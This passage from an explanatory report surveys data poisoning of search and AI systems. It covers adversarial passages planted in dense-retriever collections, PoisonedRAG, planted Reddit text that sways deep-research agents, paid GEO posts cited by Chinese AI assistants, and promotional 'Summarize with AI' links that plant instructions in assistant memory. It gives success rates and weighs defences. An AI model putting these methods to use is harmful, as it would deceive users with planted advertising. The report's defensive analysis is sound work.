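Only some of these attacks make a model learn something false. PageRank is a fixed formula with no parameters fitted to examples, so a link farm changes only its input, and the target's score of 460 is the correct result for those links. False clicks in a ranking model's training data are training-data poisoning, and deleting them doesn't undo their effect on a model that has already been trained on them.

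| False data | What it changes | How to end the direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Links from a farm | Scores from a fixed formula | Ignore the links and recalculate |
| Cloaked or injected pages | Entries in the index | Remove the pages |
| Searches | Counts behind the suggestions | Delete the searches and recount |
| Clicks, in a ranker that updates after each search | Running click averages | Subtract the clicks, if records exist |
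| Clicks, in a model trained on logs | Fitted parameters | Delete the clicks and retrain |

Whether the links, clicks or queries were false matters for repair, but a defender should otherwise treat all three as the same problem. The user sees a wrong result in each case, and investigators begin by asking who supplied the evidence and whether those sources were genuine. They may not know at first which signal was false, because a page that suddenly rises in the rankings could have new links, bought clicks or both.

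False links can also distort click data. Suppose a link farm keeps a poor page at the top of the results for a month. Some genuine users click on the page because it ranks highly, and the engine later trains a model on their clicks. Removing the farm corrects the PageRank score immediately, but the model has already learned from those clicks. The engine's operators should therefore record when a farm began to affect rankings, so that they can check the click data from that period.

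## Retrieval by meaning: passages planted in the collection

A dense retriever ranks a passage by its text alone, so an attacker who can add one passage to the collection may not need the links from other pages that a link spammer relies on. This kind of corpus poisoning works because a single passage's embedding can be close to the embeddings of many queries at once.

### One passage close to many queries

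To score a passage, a dense retriever multiplies its embedding by the query's, number by number, and adds up the results, which gives the dot product of the two. For the query (5, 1) and the passage (4, 3), the score is 5 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 23. Real embeddings often have 768 numbers, but two are enough for a drawing. Suppose shoppers ask about kettles that are quiet (A), cheap (B) and safe (C):

```
6 |  C
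5 |              P
4 |
3 |        M
2 |        B
1 |              A
0 +------------------
  0  1  2  3  4  5  6
```

The mean of the three queries, M, is (3, 3), and P is a planted passage. The table shows the scores for P, for three genuine passages and for a second planted passage whose embedding points in the same direction as P's but is shorter.

| Passage | Embedding | Query A (5, 1) | Query B (3, 2) | Query C (1, 6) |
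|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, about noise | (5, 0) | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Genuine, about price | (4, 3) | 23 | 18 | 22 |
| Genuine, about safety | (0, 5) | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Planted, ordinary length | (3.5, 3.5) | 21 | 17.5 | 24.5 |
| Planted, longer (P) | (5, 5) | 30 | 25 | 35 |

The shorter planted passage never ranks first against the genuine passages, but it ranks second for two of the three queries. P ranks above every genuine passage for all three, because the dot product increases with the length of a passage's embedding as well as with how closely its direction matches the query's.

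P's average score over the three queries is 30, the same as its score against M. The two are always equal, so an attacker who wants a high average only has to find text that scores well against the mean. A single passage stops working when the queries have little in common. For example, P would score −10 for a query at (−3, 1). Attackers therefore group similar queries and write one passage for each group.

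### How few passages were enough

*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this attack. The program starts with an ordinary passage and repeatedly picks one token (a word or part of a word) at random. It then uses gradients to estimate which replacement would most increase the passage's average score across a sample of queries, a technique called HotFlip. After 5,000 rounds the passage is gibberish, but its embedding gives it a high average score. The attacker needs the retriever's parameters and the sample queries, but the researchers measured success on queries outside that sample.

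Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the same code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. The table gives the share of queries with a planted passage in the top 20, first as reported by Zhong and colleagues and then as found by Li and colleagues. The collection held 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages.

| Retriever | 1 planted passage | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
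| Contriever | 84.2%, then 80.1% | 98.1%, then 97.2% | 99.4%, then 99.2% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned | 0.5%, then 48.4% | 52.5%, then 84.0% | 80.9%, then 96.0% |
| ANCE | 1.0%, then 1.0% | 14.7%, then 14.3% | 34.3%, then 34.5% |
| DPR | 0%, then 0% | 3.8%, then 1.3% | 18.8%, then 7.0% |

The basic Contriever learned only from unlabeled text. The other retrievers also learned from questions paired with relevant passages, which made them harder to attack. Even so, 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, appeared in the results for at least half of the queries on every retriever in the original study. The two studies disagree most about the fine-tuned Contriever. Li and colleagues suspect that the original study's figure of 0.5% is a misprint, so fine-tuning may protect a retriever much less than that figure suggests.

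Passages computed for Contriever on the Wikipedia questions also worked in other collections, appearing in the results for 94.1% of queries in a set of about 57,000 financial texts. They mostly failed on other retrievers. Zhong and colleagues measured success rates below 0.5% between closely related models and no successes between different families. When Li and colleagues moved passages among seven retrievers, most success rates were 0%. The passages also failed completely against BM25, a standard formula that ranks by shared words. An operator could have stopped them by accepting only passages that rank well under both BM25 and the dense retriever, but this wouldn't stop a readable passage that contains the words people search for.

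The reproduction also cut the attack's time per passage from about four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware by targeting the mean of each batch of queries. Li and colleagues then dropped the assumption that the attacker has any queries, and targeted the mean of groups of passages instead. With planted text equal to 0.01% of the collection (about one passage in the smaller of their two test collections and six in the larger), the attack reached more than 80% of queries on both versions of Contriever. It had little effect on DPR or on Dragon+, a newer retriever.

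Embedding length may explain much of this difference. The embeddings of passages planted against Contriever averaged 8.51 in length, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. For Dragon+ the averages were 70.87 and 65.65. An operator could look for passages with unusually long embeddings, or scale every embedding to the same length before scoring, which would remove P's advantage in the kettle example. But scaling might make genuine searches worse, because developers usually train these retrievers with the dot product.

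### Better search, smaller collections and page images

HotFlip can repeatedly pick a position where no replacement helps. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) instead consider the most promising replacements across all positions together. One planted passage reached 80.9% of the Wikipedia queries on ANCE, compared with 65.7% for HotFlip. On DPR it reached 2.2%, barely more than the 1.7% for randomly chosen replacements.

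These rates for ANCE are far higher than the 1.0% in the earlier table. The passages and the number of rounds differed, and Su and colleagues tested on a random sample of only 10,000 passages, so each query had far fewer good genuine passages to compete with the planted one. An operator who tests a small extract of a collection may therefore greatly overestimate the danger to the whole.

*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no target query. The attack starts from a document that already ranks well and generates different, uninformative text with nearly the same embedding. Generating a text took about two minutes in tests against the retriever SimLM.

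They count a success whenever the planted text ranks above the lowest-ranked relevant document, so their success rates can differ widely from how often the text reaches the top ten. On a web collection of 8.8 million passages, the success rate was 98.4%, but the planted text reached the top ten for only 43.4% of queries. Those queries had an average of 95 relevant passages each, so outranking the last one was easy. On a collection of questions from the site Quora, with an average of 1.6 relevant texts per query, the success rate was only 4.3%, although the planted text reached the top ten for 32% of queries. HotFlip reached the top ten more often on both collections.

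The newer attack's texts would be much harder than HotFlip's to catch with a filter that removes text a language model predicts badly. On the web collection, their average perplexity was 189, compared with 6,033 for HotFlip's. They also transferred to other retrievers better than HotFlip's on most datasets, though less well to DPR and RankLLaMA than to the other two retrievers tested. Retraining SimLM with 7,000 of these texts as examples of wrong results reduced the attack's success rate by only 7.9% in relative terms.

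Attackers have more freedom with retrievers that read documents as images, because they can change a pixel slightly but can only replace a word with another word. Zhuang and colleagues planted one altered screenshot among about 1.2 million. It reached the top ten for 41.9% of unseen queries on the retriever DSE and 26.4% on another, ColPali. When they targeted ten similar queries known in advance, the screenshot ranked first in all 3,000 attempts, even though they started with the least relevant pages in the collection.

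The screenshots' success varied across collections on other subjects. On DSE, a screenshot reached the top five for 69% of queries about a set of scanned documents but for only 1% of queries about French business documents. The attack could also leave the original page readable. For the known queries, altering a margin of about 3% around the page put it in the top five every time.

### From a retrieved passage to a changed answer

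A nonsense passage in the top 20 spoils a list of results, but it probably won't make a language model recommend a particular kettle. To change a written answer, an attacker needs the retriever to return the planted passage and the language model to use it. If the retriever returns it for 60% of questions and the model uses it in half of those cases, the attack changes 30% of the answers.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) builds its attack around these two conditions. It targets retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from passages that a retriever supplies. Each planted text has one part that makes it resemble the target question and another that supports the attacker's answer. The conditions can conflict, since a text that only repeats the question would rank highly but support no answer.

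The researchers planted five texts per question among the same 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, and the language model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions. Five other attacks succeeded less than 70% of the time. The attacker couldn't read the collection or query the retriever or the language model.

Five texts are about 0.0002% of the collection, but that share is a poor measure of the risk. If the system gives the model five passages for a question and all five are planted, everything the model reads about that question is false. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricts the attacker to one text per question, so genuine passages can also be retrieved, and still reports better results than existing attacks.

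The choice of language model affects the second condition. Su and colleagues repeated PoisonedRAG with their own search method, this time with access to the retriever's parameters. The success rate on the Wikipedia questions was 68% with Vicuna-33B, an open model, and 97% with GPT-4. Both models are old, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more capable model will reject a false passage.

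PoisonedRAG assumes that the attacker can write to the collection. Zou and colleagues argue that this is possible through Wikipedia, websites or company insiders. They cite an earlier study's estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. The assumption is reasonable for a collection that copies public pages, but much less so for a company's reviewed manuals, where the attacker would need an insider or a break-in. Even on the open web, a search engine may not return the page an attacker publishes.

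### Why many questions lead to the same pages

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), a study from Cornell Tech, addresses both problems by looking for pages that the public can edit and that AI search assistants already use. It examines deep-research agents, which run many web searches for one question and write a long report with citations. The researchers gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink.

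An attacker can't predict the exact searches, because an agent words them differently each time. But differently worded searches on one topic often lead to the same few discussions. For instance, one long forum thread where customers explain how they cancelled an internet contract can match dozens of phrasings. User-generated content made up 17–23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit.

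The researchers called a page recurring if an agent retrieved it for at least two questions on the same topic. Each system had recurring user-generated pages for at least 10 of the 11 topics. OmniThink retrieved one product-comparison video for 11 questions. The number of recurring pages varied widely by topic. STORM had 48 about cancelling service with the internet provider Comcast but only one about weight-loss supplements, possibly because health authorities' websites dominate those results. STORM and Co-STORM also shared 37 recurring pages, so an edit to one of those pages could affect both systems.

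For two commercial products, the researchers could see only the citations. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research but three of 748 (0.4%) in OpenAI Deep Research. OpenAI's product may still read such pages without citing them.

### What about 13 words did

Zhang and colleagues placed software between each open system and Google's search results instead of publishing anything on the live web. The software changed the results only if they included the chosen page, in which case it added about 13 words praising an invented product or service to that page's short excerpt. The table shows what happened when the researchers altered one page per topic.

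| Share of runs | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent retrieved the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| The report cited it | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| The report named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| The report named it, among runs that retrieved the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

According to the study's abstract, agents retrieved the text in 57–76% of runs, and 38–51% of reports cited it. In the detailed results, however, 38–51% is the share of reports that named the product, counting only runs in which the agent retrieved the page. Across all runs, 34–61% of reports cited the page and 22–37% named the product.

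Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it retrieved it, so the main obstacle was getting the page retrieved. OmniThink passes on only the pieces of text most similar to each section of its report, which filtered out some of the planted words. After retrieval, success also depended on the subject, with an invented roadside-assistance service appearing in 45–100% of reports and an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. Altering three pages per topic raised the overall share of reports that named the product to 33–46%.

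The excerpt test favours the attacker because a real search engine selects which words of a page to show and might leave out a new comment at the end of a long thread. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested whole Reddit threads, planting about 130 words at the end of each of three threads per topic. The planted text was only 0.5–3.9% of what the agents retrieved, but 18–31% of all reports named the product.

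In another test with 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM retrieved the planted text in 99 runs and recommended a compound that doesn't exist in 46, or 10% of the total. These questions were more varied than those in the main test, which probably explains the lower rate.

Other features of the simulation limit how far its results apply to real attacks. The researchers chose the pages by watching the agents' searches, whereas an outsider would have to guess from ordinary searches. No moderator could delete the planted words, and the researchers didn't measure how long such posts survive or how soon search engines index them. All three systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a newer model might be harder to mislead. On the other hand, the planted words always came last, and an attacker whose comment reached the top of a thread might do better.

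### What each defence cost or missed

Zhang and colleagues tested or estimated the cost of several defences and concluded that none stopped the attack without making the reports worse, though their evidence is stronger for some defences than for others.

| Defence | Cost or result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block eight user-generated platforms | Pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the quality score from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5 | Loses genuine advice and misses other sites that the public can edit |
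| Ask a language model to check each user-generated text | 7–11% more model calls | No measured detection rate |
| Ask it to check every retrieved text | 33–61% more model calls | No measured detection rate |
| Remove text with high perplexity | Would discard genuine posts first | Planted text was more fluent than genuine text |
| Compare the report with a clean one | The two were very similar | The operator rarely has a clean report |

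Blocking the platforms removes the route the researchers used, and the measured loss of quality was tiny. The researchers argue that their scores mostly reflect how well the language model writes and barely measure the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, but then the study hasn't shown a large loss of quality either. They tested blocking only on Co-STORM, which ran no extra searches to replace the missing pages. An operator could block these platforms for questions about medicines, where a false recommendation is dangerous, and keep them for questions about restaurants.

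A small classifier trained to recognise planted text would use less compute per check than a large model. But no suitable set of labelled examples exists, and the classifier might discard honest posts that recommend a brand.

The perplexity test compared 300 excerpts containing planted text with 300 genuine ones of similar length. Planted excerpts tended to have lower perplexity, as the poisoned tweets about AI did in the sentiment experiments. Looking for low scores instead of high ones wouldn't help much, because the best of three methods had an AUC of 0.675, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

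In the final test, reports that named the invented product closely resembled the clean reports for the same questions, with average similarity scores of 0.86–0.89. Clean reports on the same topic scored only 0.72–0.80 against one another, but they answered different questions, so they would differ more anyway. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been fairer. Even then, adding one sentence, which may be all an attacker needs, could easily leave the similarity score for the whole report almost unchanged.

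## AI search assistants: planted posts and planted memories

The Cornell Tech researchers planted their text in a simulation, but other researchers have published posts on the live web and recorded what deployed AI search assistants did with them. Suppose such a post claims that a Ploverton kettle boils in 40 seconds. An assistant may cite the post as a source, repeat the claim, or recommend the kettle, and it can do any one of these without the others. For example, it may cite the post only for the kettle's price, or repeat the claim only to question it. There is strong evidence that assistants cite planted posts, but much less evidence that the posts change what assistants recommend.

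### Which sites assistants cite, and who can post there

In March 2026 Liu and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, put 120 questions about products, technical documentation, news and opinions to ten assistants, six Chinese and four mainly English-language. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. Grok supplied more than a third of the citations, about 52 per question, while Qwen supplied fewer than seven per question. Totals for all ten assistants therefore reflect Grok's citations more than any other assistant's.

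Some assistants depend heavily on a few sites. Baidu's Wenxin took 70.8% of its citations from its 20 most-cited domains, whereas DeepSeek took 20.5% from its own top 20. On average, two assistants' top-20 lists shared only about seven domains. Some assistants also cited their own makers' sites more than other assistants did. ByteDance sites made up 25.9% of the citations from ByteDance's Doubao, 13.5 times their share in the other assistants' citations. A company that wants to know where false posts about it could do harm therefore has to check each assistant separately.

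For each assistant, six to ten of the ten most-cited domains let ordinary users publish. Some of the cited pages may still come from organizations, such as a broadcaster's video on YouTube. To test how easy posting was, Liu and colleagues tried to open three accounts on each of 22 sites and publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. On 15 sites, the barriers to both registering and posting were low or medium. On 18, new posts appeared within minutes or without any visible review.

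The exceptions included two heavily cited sites. Reddit, which four assistants cited 572 times in total, expected new users to earn a reputation first, and its communities were strict about deleting posts. Toutiao, Doubao's most-cited source, let people publish only if they had at least 1,000 followers.

### A concept, an opinion and a keyboard

In April, Liu and colleagues published 27 articles, putting one on each of three topics on each of nine sites. The topics were a made-up engineering concept, whether AI will replace junior programmers, and a made-up keyboard. Every article contained markers, invented names or figures that neither the assistants nor ordinary web searches had returned beforehand. The researchers then asked each assistant five questions per topic every day for a week. They counted a citation when an answer linked to one of their articles and a repetition when it contained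 a marker.

Eight of the ten assistants cited articles on the made-up concept within seven days. Two of the eight, Perplexity and Yuanbao, never repeated a marker. Qwen cited articles on the other two topics but none on the concept, and DeepSeek cited nothing.

The published rates for each topic count answers only from the day an assistant first cited an article, and leave out assistants that never cited one. Over the whole week, only 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated a marker. The last two columns of the table give estimated whole-week rates for each topic, assuming that the 1,004 answers were split evenly among the three topics.

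| Topic | Assistants that cited an article | Cited, after first citation | Repeated, after first citation | Cited, whole week | Repeated, whole week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% | about 39% | about 20% |
| Opinion on programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% | about 5% | about 1% |
| Made-up keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% | about 9% | about 1% |

The concept was the easiest case for an attacker, because nobody else had written about it. The web already contained much discussion about AI and programmers, which may have crowded out the planted articles. The keyboard was also new, but the questions were about which keyboard to choose, and an answer could name many real ones instead. Liu and colleagues caution that the topics differed in several ways, so they can't say which difference mattered.

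Once Qwen had started to cite the keyboard articles, it did so in 20 of 35 answers but repeated a marker in only one. The final questions were about whether to buy the keyboard, but Liu and colleagues didn't count how many answers recommended it. They say explicitly that they don't claim to be able to control recommendations.

They then repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including a toy, a bookstore and a television show, and published three posts about each. At least one assistant cited or repeated the posts on nine of the ten. The exception was a storage box whose name the assistants apparently misread. Over the week, 32.4% of the 2,100 answers cited a post and 28.8% repeated a marker. The number of assistants that cited posts about a given subject ranged from none to eight, so even an invented name didn't guarantee success.

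These rates are much higher than those for the keyboard, but they are less relevant to most shoppers, who ask for a good kettle rather than asking about a brand they have never heard of.

### Where the posts appeared and how long they lasted

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the choice of site matters. They wrote a pair of matched articles about each of five little-known travel destinations, and put one on a site that the assistants often cited and the other on a site that they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in an answer first. The researchers then added more posts to the less-cited sites. The most successful of these needed 20 posts before an assistant used one, and 40 posts on the researchers' own website got no citations within a week.

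Publishing more posts on one often-cited site seemed to increase citations, though with diminishing returns. A subject with one post received 24 citations across the ten assistants, and a subject with 20 posts received 128. But each post count used a different invented subject, so some of the difference may come from the subjects themselves.

The researchers deleted all 27 original articles after 11 days, and citations fell but didn't stop. Doubao was still citing the articles about the made-up concept on day 15, when the measurements ended. This is probably because assistants or their search systems keep copies of pages for a while.

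### One purchase for $14

Liu and colleagues paid a GEO service $14 to test whether an attacker could hire someone else to plant posts. They invented a medical-sounding imaging technique, and the seller published 13 posts about it on five sites within 28 minutes of payment. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its markers when the researchers asked about the technique.

Four of the 13 posts were on Toutiao, which didn't let new accounts publish. The seller got around this rule by using established accounts, whose earlier posts advertised unrelated businesses.

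The test involved one purchase and one invented subject, and it succeeded with one assistant. It shows that paid posts can get an assistant to cite them and repeat their claim within about an hour and a half, but it doesn't give a success rate or show that the same $14 would have got a real product recommended over its competitors.

### A wristband that didn't exist

The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV came closer to demonstrating a recommendation. On its consumer-rights programme of 15 March 2026, an industry insider invented a health wristband with absurd features like "quantum entanglement sensing". CCTV's account, which Huanqiu reposted as *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*, gives the order of events.

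The insider had a commercial program write promotional articles and publish two of them. Two hours later he asked one assistant about the wristband by name. It repeated the invented claims and said the wristband would suit older people. Over the next three days he published 11 more articles, most of them disguised as expert tests. He then asked for a health wristband without naming one, and two assistants ranked his invention near the top of their recommendations.

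The second question matters more because an ordinary shopper might ask it. The demonstration shows that planted posts can lead to a recommendation, but not how often they do, because CCTV didn't name the assistants, say how many the insider tried, or describe any repeated tests. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, writes that the recommendations came within hours of the posts, but CCTV describes three days of posting beforehand.

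According to Cheng, ByteDance said that systems of this kind did not affect Doubao, and Alibaba said that they did not affect Qwen's core reasoning ability. Alibaba's reply doesn't settle the matter, because an assistant that reasons as designed can still reach a false answer from a false page. ByteDance's reply is hard to reconcile with the April experiment, in which Doubao, after first citing the articles about the made-up concept, repeated their markers in 23 of 35 answers.

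### How Chinese regulators responded

On 16 March, China's market regulator promised to investigate the cases shown on the programme and publish the results (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese Watchdogs Vow to Crack Down on Consumer Rights Breaches*). Zhang lists raids and inquiries by local authorities but does not link any of them to the wristband. Cheng noted at the time that China had no regulations specifically about GEO.

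*GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that China's Advertising Law requires advertising to be recognisable as such, and that a 2024 official guide extends this to online articles that promote goods without a label. Under that standard, an unlabelled paid article breaks the rules even if everything in it is true.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, began a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI on 30 April, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) reports that the campaign also covered AI data poisoning. On 2 September, a bulletin from the regulator named malicious marketing through generative engine optimization (GEO) as a form of data poisoning.

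According to China Media Project, Chinese officials and state journals use "AI poisoning" and related terms more broadly than this report does, applying them also to ideological threats and attacks by hostile forces. A Chinese crackdown on AI poisoning may therefore serve political aims as well as protect shoppers.

### A network of 1,985 accounts

Tang and colleagues tried to measure a whole commercial operation, whereas CCTV's insider had planted only a handful of articles. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO seller, then looked at other posts from the accounts that published them. They searched three Chinese publishing sites for the brands those accounts promoted, found more accounts, and repeated the process.

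Many genuine accounts also mention brands, so the researchers looked for signs of coordination. They counted an account as coordinated if it promoted several clients, shared copied headlines with another account, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. They collected the articles of 1,985 such accounts and classified 466,357 of these articles as placements, meaning paid promotional articles. Only the two articles the researchers ordered themselves are known to be paid, and they inferred that the rest were.

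Posting times and shared headlines are good evidence that the accounts were coordinated. On Bilibili, one of the three sites, the typical account promoting a smaller brand shared 61.5% of its active weeks with another account promoting the same brand, compared with the 29.4% expected from random timing. The researchers also found 363 pairs of accounts on different sites that repeatedly used the same headlines, typically about half an hour apart. These patterns don't show who runs the accounts, and several agencies may be involved.

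The evidence about individual accounts is weaker. A person who checked 72 Bilibili accounts judged 65 to be part of the network and seven to be ordinary. The rule accepted 60 of the 65 but also five of the seven, so 92.3% of the accounts it accepted were correct, only slightly more than the 90.3% it would have scored by accepting all 72. Wrongly accepted accounts inflate the count, but the search probably missed about a third of the Bilibili accounts it could have found, so the true network could be larger or smaller than the count.

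The labels on articles are uncertain too. A human annotator agreed with 89% of the labels in a sample of 153 articles. At that rate, about 80,000 of the 732,627 articles collected would have the wrong label.

Most of the placements advertised ordinary goods, though among those for smaller brands, 17% were for health products and 14% for financial services. Half of the network's Bilibili accounts had nine followers or fewer, but their articles can still benefit advertisers if a search engine or an assistant finds them. The articles increasingly looked like answers to shoppers' questions, as ranked lists and buying recommendations grew from 16% of placements on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025.

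### How many cited pages came from the network

Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants ten questions in October 2026, usually three times each. Nine of the questions were about product or service categories that the network promotes, such as road bikes. In response to those nine questions, the assistants cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve.

The share from the network depends on which pages are counted. The strict measure counts only pages by a known network account. The middle measure adds pages on any site if the page's headline matches a network article or its byline names a network account. The broad measure adds every page that names the client, including genuine news and reviews.

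| Assistant | Strict | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine together | 4.5% | 7.2% | 20% |
| Wenxin | 18% | 22% | 38% |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% |

The 20% figure is therefore an upper limit on how many pages someone paid for, not an estimate. Removing pages by genuine news outlets and some mistaken matches lowered the strict share to 3.9% and the middle share to 5.8%. The researchers also chose categories that the network was promoting, so the figures don't describe assistants' citations in general.

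Wenxin stands out partly because 27% of its citations were to Baijiahao, a publishing site that Baidu also owns. Most of the other assistants rarely cited the three sites directly and reached the network's articles through copies elsewhere, so blocking the three sites would do little to stop those assistants from reaching the articles.

The researchers tested older ChatGPT models through a programming interface, so the ChatGPT figures may not match what users of the app saw. They left out Doubao, which had been so responsive in the Fudan tests, because it blocks access from outside mainland China.

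### Why being named isn't evidence of an effect

In a second test, Tang and colleagues chose 14 clients with long-running campaigns and asked eight assistants one question about each client's category, three times per assistant. Of the 334 answers, 52% named the client and 68% named the category's leading brand.

The comparison with the leaders doesn't show that the placements lifted obscure brands almost to the leaders' level, because the brands may already have been well known. For example, if a client was already the country's third-largest bicycle maker, assistants might have named it in 50% of answers without any placements, or in 10%. To measure the placements' effect, the researchers would have needed similar brands that had bought no placements, or answers from before the campaigns began.

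Even the gap between 52% and 68% is uncertain. The 334 answers came from only 14 questions, and answers to the same question tend to agree. In five categories, the assistants named the client at least 79% of the time, and in four others they did so at most 17% of the time. Once the researchers accounted for the similarity among answers to the same question, the difference between clients and leaders was no longer statistically significant.

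Among the 14 clients, those that published more weren't named more often. All 14 had large campaigns, so this result alone is weak evidence about whether placements work. But a separate test of 40 clients, from the smallest campaigns to the largest, also found no relationship between the number of placements and being named. If placements worked reliably, one would expect some relationship.

One result is consistent with placements having an effect. In the first test, the client appeared in 59% of answers when at least one cited page mentioned it, and in 15% otherwise. But popular brands are more likely to appear both on web pages and in answers, even without placements. Tang and colleagues describe all these results as associations, yet claim in their abstract that the work demonstrates that placements are effective, which the measurements don't support.

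An AI search assistant can also name a firm without recommending it. When the researchers asked whether a stock-advice firm from the network was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that a regulator had penalised it.

The network's claims can still reach users. One client, a bicycle brand, had 1,185 placements from 188 accounts. Many of the placements described the country's bicycle makers as "one king and four queens", with the client as king. Wenxin repeated this claim in two of three answers, and Gemini repeated it from a network article, but Google's AI Overviews named a rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. The researchers couldn't tell which page Wenxin had taken the claim from, because two of the pages it cited shared a long passage.

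### Planted memories

Once an instruction is stored in an assistant's memory, it doesn't have to compete with other pages to be found every time someone asks a question, as a planted post does. The companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft reported on in February 2026 were trying to plant such instructions.

Each button is a link that opens an assistant with a request already filled in. When the user clicks it, the assistant receives the hidden instruction together with the request for a summary. The same links can arrive by email.

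Microsoft examined links to AI services in email traffic over 60 days. It found about 50 different promotional prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Most of the prompts Microsoft published were instructions to treat the promoted company as an authority, but the most aggressive were meant to store whole passages of advertising in the assistant's memory. Ready-made tools for building buttons with such prompts were freely available, which may explain why so many companies used similar wording.

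These figures count attempts. Fifty different prompts could have appeared in 50 emails or in 50,000, and Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction, or how many later answers changed. Each step reduces the number of people affected. As a hypothetical example, if 10,000 people receive a link, 2% click it, half of their assistants store the instruction, and it changes a relevant answer for one in five of those users, the link affects 20 people.

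Microsoft shows, using a fictional website, that a click can add the site to an assistant's stored list of trusted sources. The demonstration does not show that this changes the assistant's recommendations weeks later. Microsoft also says that the prompts worked better on some assistants than on others, that this changed over time, and that some behaviour reported earlier no longer occurred in its own assistant, Copilot.

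Microsoft nevertheless describes the technique as already widespread. Finding 31 companies in one set of email links is a reason for concern, but nobody can calculate how common the prompts were without knowing how many links Microsoft examined. The count also leaves out buttons on web pages that nobody linked to by email. To measure lasting effects, researchers could create matched accounts, store an instruction in half of them, and compare the recommendations over several weeks.

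### Where legitimate optimization ends

Companies have an ordinary reason to practise GEO. A kettle maker whose customers ask assistants which kettle to buy will want its product pages to be easy to find and understand. Much of the industry sells this kind of help. Liu and colleagues found that most of the 13 GEO providers they looked at offered to monitor assistants' answers about a client and to write or rewrite its web content. Fewer advertised posting on several outside sites, though the study gives their number as three in one place and six in another.

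One seller defended the practice to CCTV by saying that an assistant will naturally put a client first once it has enough evidence from different sources, Huanqiu reports. That argument would be fair if the sources were independent, but when one seller writes all of them, their agreement is misleading even if each article is accurate. Another seller said more frankly that the method works because people trust the answer when they don't know it is advertising. A third admitted that the practice was wrong but said that businesses loved it, each hoping that its rivals wouldn't use it.

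These arguments suggest four questions for judging a campaign: whether its claims are true, whether the article discloses who paid for it, whether the writer poses as a customer or an independent expert, and whether the campaign uses many accounts to imitate separate voices. The campaign for CCTV's wristband failed on all four. An accurate but unlabelled article by an agency fails only on the second, and people who accept unlabelled marketing elsewhere may see nothing wrong with it. Where a writer poses as a customer, laws against fake reviews may also apply.

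Caixin Global reports that listed companies meet GEO sellers before announcing their earnings, to shape what assistants tell investors. The sellers promise that 80% to 90% of investors who ask will see the company's preferred version. Nobody has independently confirmed this claim, and it is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' finding that clients in some categories were rarely named despite large campaigns. Caixin Global adds that Chinese law doesn't clearly define GEO abuse or establish who is liable for it.

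Google's spam policies prohibit producing large numbers of unoriginal pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people or software write them. Enforcing such a rule depends on recognising the pages as one campaign. The 1,185 placements for the bicycle brand averaged only about six per account, so a moderator checking one account at a time would have seen little sign of mass production.

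Responsibility is also divided. The site that hosts a post checks it against its rules, and a harmless-looking article about kettles will usually pass. The company that runs the assistant decides whether to cite the article, but can't see who paid for it. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for accounts that suddenly change subject, near-identical posts on several sites, and new pages that assistants cite unusually fast. They haven't tested how well these signs work, and warn that none proves that anyone paid. The client may not know what happened either, because it may have hired an agency without asking how the agency distributes articles.

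Rules about the wording of articles are easy to get around. CCTV's broadcast had used ranked lists as its main example. Between December 2025 and September 2026, titles with rankings fell from 50% to 18% of placements on the network's main Bilibili accounts, while titles built around a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts publishing placements each month didn't fall after the broadcast. In early September, around the time of the regulator's bulletin, the bicycle brand's campaign also dropped rankings from most of its new articles. Many of the new articles criticised misleading rankings or AI answers before presenting the client's "real" position.

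Tang and colleagues can't tell whether the sellers were avoiding enforcement or their clients wanted something different. Either way, a filter trained on the old headlines would have missed many of the new ones, even though they came mostly from accounts that had promoted the brand before. The researchers therefore recommend that sites and regulators look at groups of accounts, and that assistants count matching articles from one group as a single source.

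## Testing how much poison a service can take

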